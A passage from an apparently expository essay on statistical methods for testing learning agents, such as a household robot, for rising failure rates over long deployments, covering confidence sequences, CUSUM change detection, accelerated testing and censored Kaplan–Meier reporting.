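$$\text{ordinary: } P(\mu \in C_n) \ge 0.95 \text{ for each } n, \qquad \text{sequence: } P(\mu \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \ge 0.95.$$

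The ordinary guarantee holds only if the tester fixed $n$ before seeing any data. With a confidence sequence, the tester can check the result after every observation and stop whenever it is clear enough. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, constructed sequences whose intervals shrink towards zero width as data accumulates.

The drawback is a wider interval at any given moment. Suppose a frozen copy of the robot tips 20 mugs in 1,000 passes. An ordinary 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. A simple confidence sequence, which gives all possible rates equal weight in advance, runs from about 0.7% to 4.2%.

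An agent's rate may also change during the test. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops methods for detecting such changes that need few assumptions about the data and limit how often they raise false alarms. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes the trade-off a designer has to make between the average run length, which is the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay, which is the time from a real change to the alarm.

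Here is how a simple detector would work for the household robot. The tester accepts a rate of up to 2% of passes on which the robot tips a mug, and wants to know quickly if it rises to 10%. Every night, 20 forked copies each pass one mug. The detector keeps a score that starts at 1. A tipped mug multiplies it by $0.10/0.02 = 5$, and a clean pass multiplies it by $0.90/0.98 \approx 0.918$. At a rate of 2%, the average multiplier is

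$$0.02 \times 5 + 0.98 \times 0.918 \approx 1,$$

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. It follows that the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test lasts. This gives the tester a valid test at any stopping time.

This version reacts slowly in a long deployment. A well-behaved robot mostly adds clean passes, so after 50 nights the score has typically fallen to about $10^{-22}$. If the rate then rose to 10%, the score would need about 32 nights to climb to 20. The tester can prevent this delay by raising the score back to 1 whenever it falls below 1, a method called CUSUM. This no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it does limit how often false alarms occur. If the tester sounds the alarm when the score reaches 7,300, false alarms come at least 7,300 passes apart on average, which is a year at 20 passes a night. If the rate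 rises to 10%, the alarm sounds after about 100 passes, or five nights.

A tester could instead look at each night separately and raise an alarm whenever at least two of the 20 copies tip a mug. The tester would usually detect the change within two nights. But a robot that never exceeds the 2% limit can still trigger about 22 false alarms a year, and the engineers may soon start to ignore them.

The robot can change between passes. The detector only requires that, as long as the robot is acceptable, each pass has at most a 2% chance of an accident given everything that happened before. The 20 copies share a house, so if they all encounter the same badly placed mug, several may tip it for the same reason. The tester should choose the mug's position separately for each copy.

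*Who Drifted* (2026) compared methods for detecting drift in systems where a language model grades the output and may itself drift. A common method, a significance test on the most recent data, raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of the streams without drift in the paper's two datasets. A method that remains valid whenever the test is stopped raised false alarms on 3% of such streams and still detected between 83% and 100% of the real changes.

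### Learning more from each run

Engineers who test mechanical parts often shorten the test by making the conditions harsher. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this depends on a known source of stress and a smooth relation between stress and failure. Software usually has neither, because its failures tend to come from unusual combinations of events. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing as a way to find faults, not to estimate how often the software will fail.

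Learning creates a further problem. If the tester puts ten times as many mugs in the house, the robot passes ten years' worth of mugs in one year, but it also gets ten times the practice. A robot that would forget the rule during a quiet winter may remember it in the crowded house, so the harsher test could make the robot look safer. The tester can still use crowded houses to find new kinds of accident, but shouldn't divide the accident count by ten to predict how many accidents will happen in an ordinary home.

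Another way to save time is to make the environment change faster. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) does something similar for language-model agents by injecting events that happen in deployment, such as memory compression or deletion. A tester who fits ten years of furniture changes into one year assumes that the damage depends on the number of changes, not on how quickly they happen.

There are reasons to doubt that a learning agent's failures depend only on the number of changes and not on their speed. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), PPO's performance degraded badly over 100 million steps as the floor under a simulated four-legged robot kept changing. But a network can also lose plasticity on an unchanging floor and keep it when change is gradual, so the number of changes can't be the whole explanation. Faster changes may therefore cause failures in a test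 that wouldn't happen in a real home. The tester can check for this by running the same changes at normal, double and four times the speed. If the number of violations per change stays the same, the faster test is more credible, at least within that range.

Running many lifetimes in parallel keeps the conditions the same, but it doesn't make any single robot older. For the agent whose hazard rises in proportion to time, splitting a budget of ten million steps into ten lifetimes of one million gives a 40% chance of revealing at least one failure, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. A single lifetime of ten million steps gives a 99.4% chance. For the agent with a constant hazard, both plans give a 40% chance.

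Long lifetimes are therefore better for exposing drift, while differences between robots are easier to find by running many lifetimes. A sensible plan is to run as many lifetimes as the developer's claim requires, each as long as the longest period the claim covers. The developer can then add shorter lifetimes to look for early failures. If full lifetimes are too expensive to test, the developer can shorten the deployment instead. For example, a manufacturer that has tested only 300 days could reset each robot's learned state every 300 days. The resident would lose what the robot had learned about her, but no robot would run longer than the tested period without a reset.

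### What to report

Some lifetimes will end before the agent fails, and the tester has to decide how to count them. Suppose ten robots start a 300-day test. Three have their first failure on days 40, 120 and 210, a simulator crash ends a fourth robot's run on day 100 before it has failed, and the other six reach day 300 without a failure. The average time to failure among the first three is 123 days, but that average ignores the seven robots that had not failed when their runs ended.

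The solution is to treat the seven clean runs as censored, meaning that the first failure, if there is one, comes after the last observation. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for agents that reach its limit of 20 steps without the event it studies. It reports Kaplan–Meier curves, which multiply together the shares of remaining runs that survive each failure. For the ten robots, 10 were running on day 40, 8 on day 120 and 7 on day 210, so the estimated share with no failure by day 300 is

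$$\frac{9}{10} \times \frac{7}{8} \times \frac{6}{7} = 0.675.$$

The area under this curve gives the average number of failure-free days within the test, here about 244 out of 300.

A benchmark report should state the number and length of the lifetimes and how the tester chose the houses, then give the measures below. Each measure has its own limit on how far its result generalizes.

| Measure | What to publish | How far the claim extends |
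|---|---|---|
| Time to first failure | Kaplan–Meier curve for each kind of failure, with the number of lifetimes still running | To the end of the test |
| Peak | Most violations in any window of fixed length, with the worst lifetime shown separately | To the kinds of change included in the test |
| Cumulative cost | Total per lifetime, with the spread between lifetimes and the work completed | To lifetimes of the tested length; doubling it for twice the time assumes a constant rate |
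| Trend | Violations per opportunity, early and late in the same lifetimes, with an interval | To the end of the test; any later forecast must state the assumed hazard |
| Recovery time | Time until violations return to their earlier rate, with unfinished recoveries marked as censored | To the longest period observed after a change |
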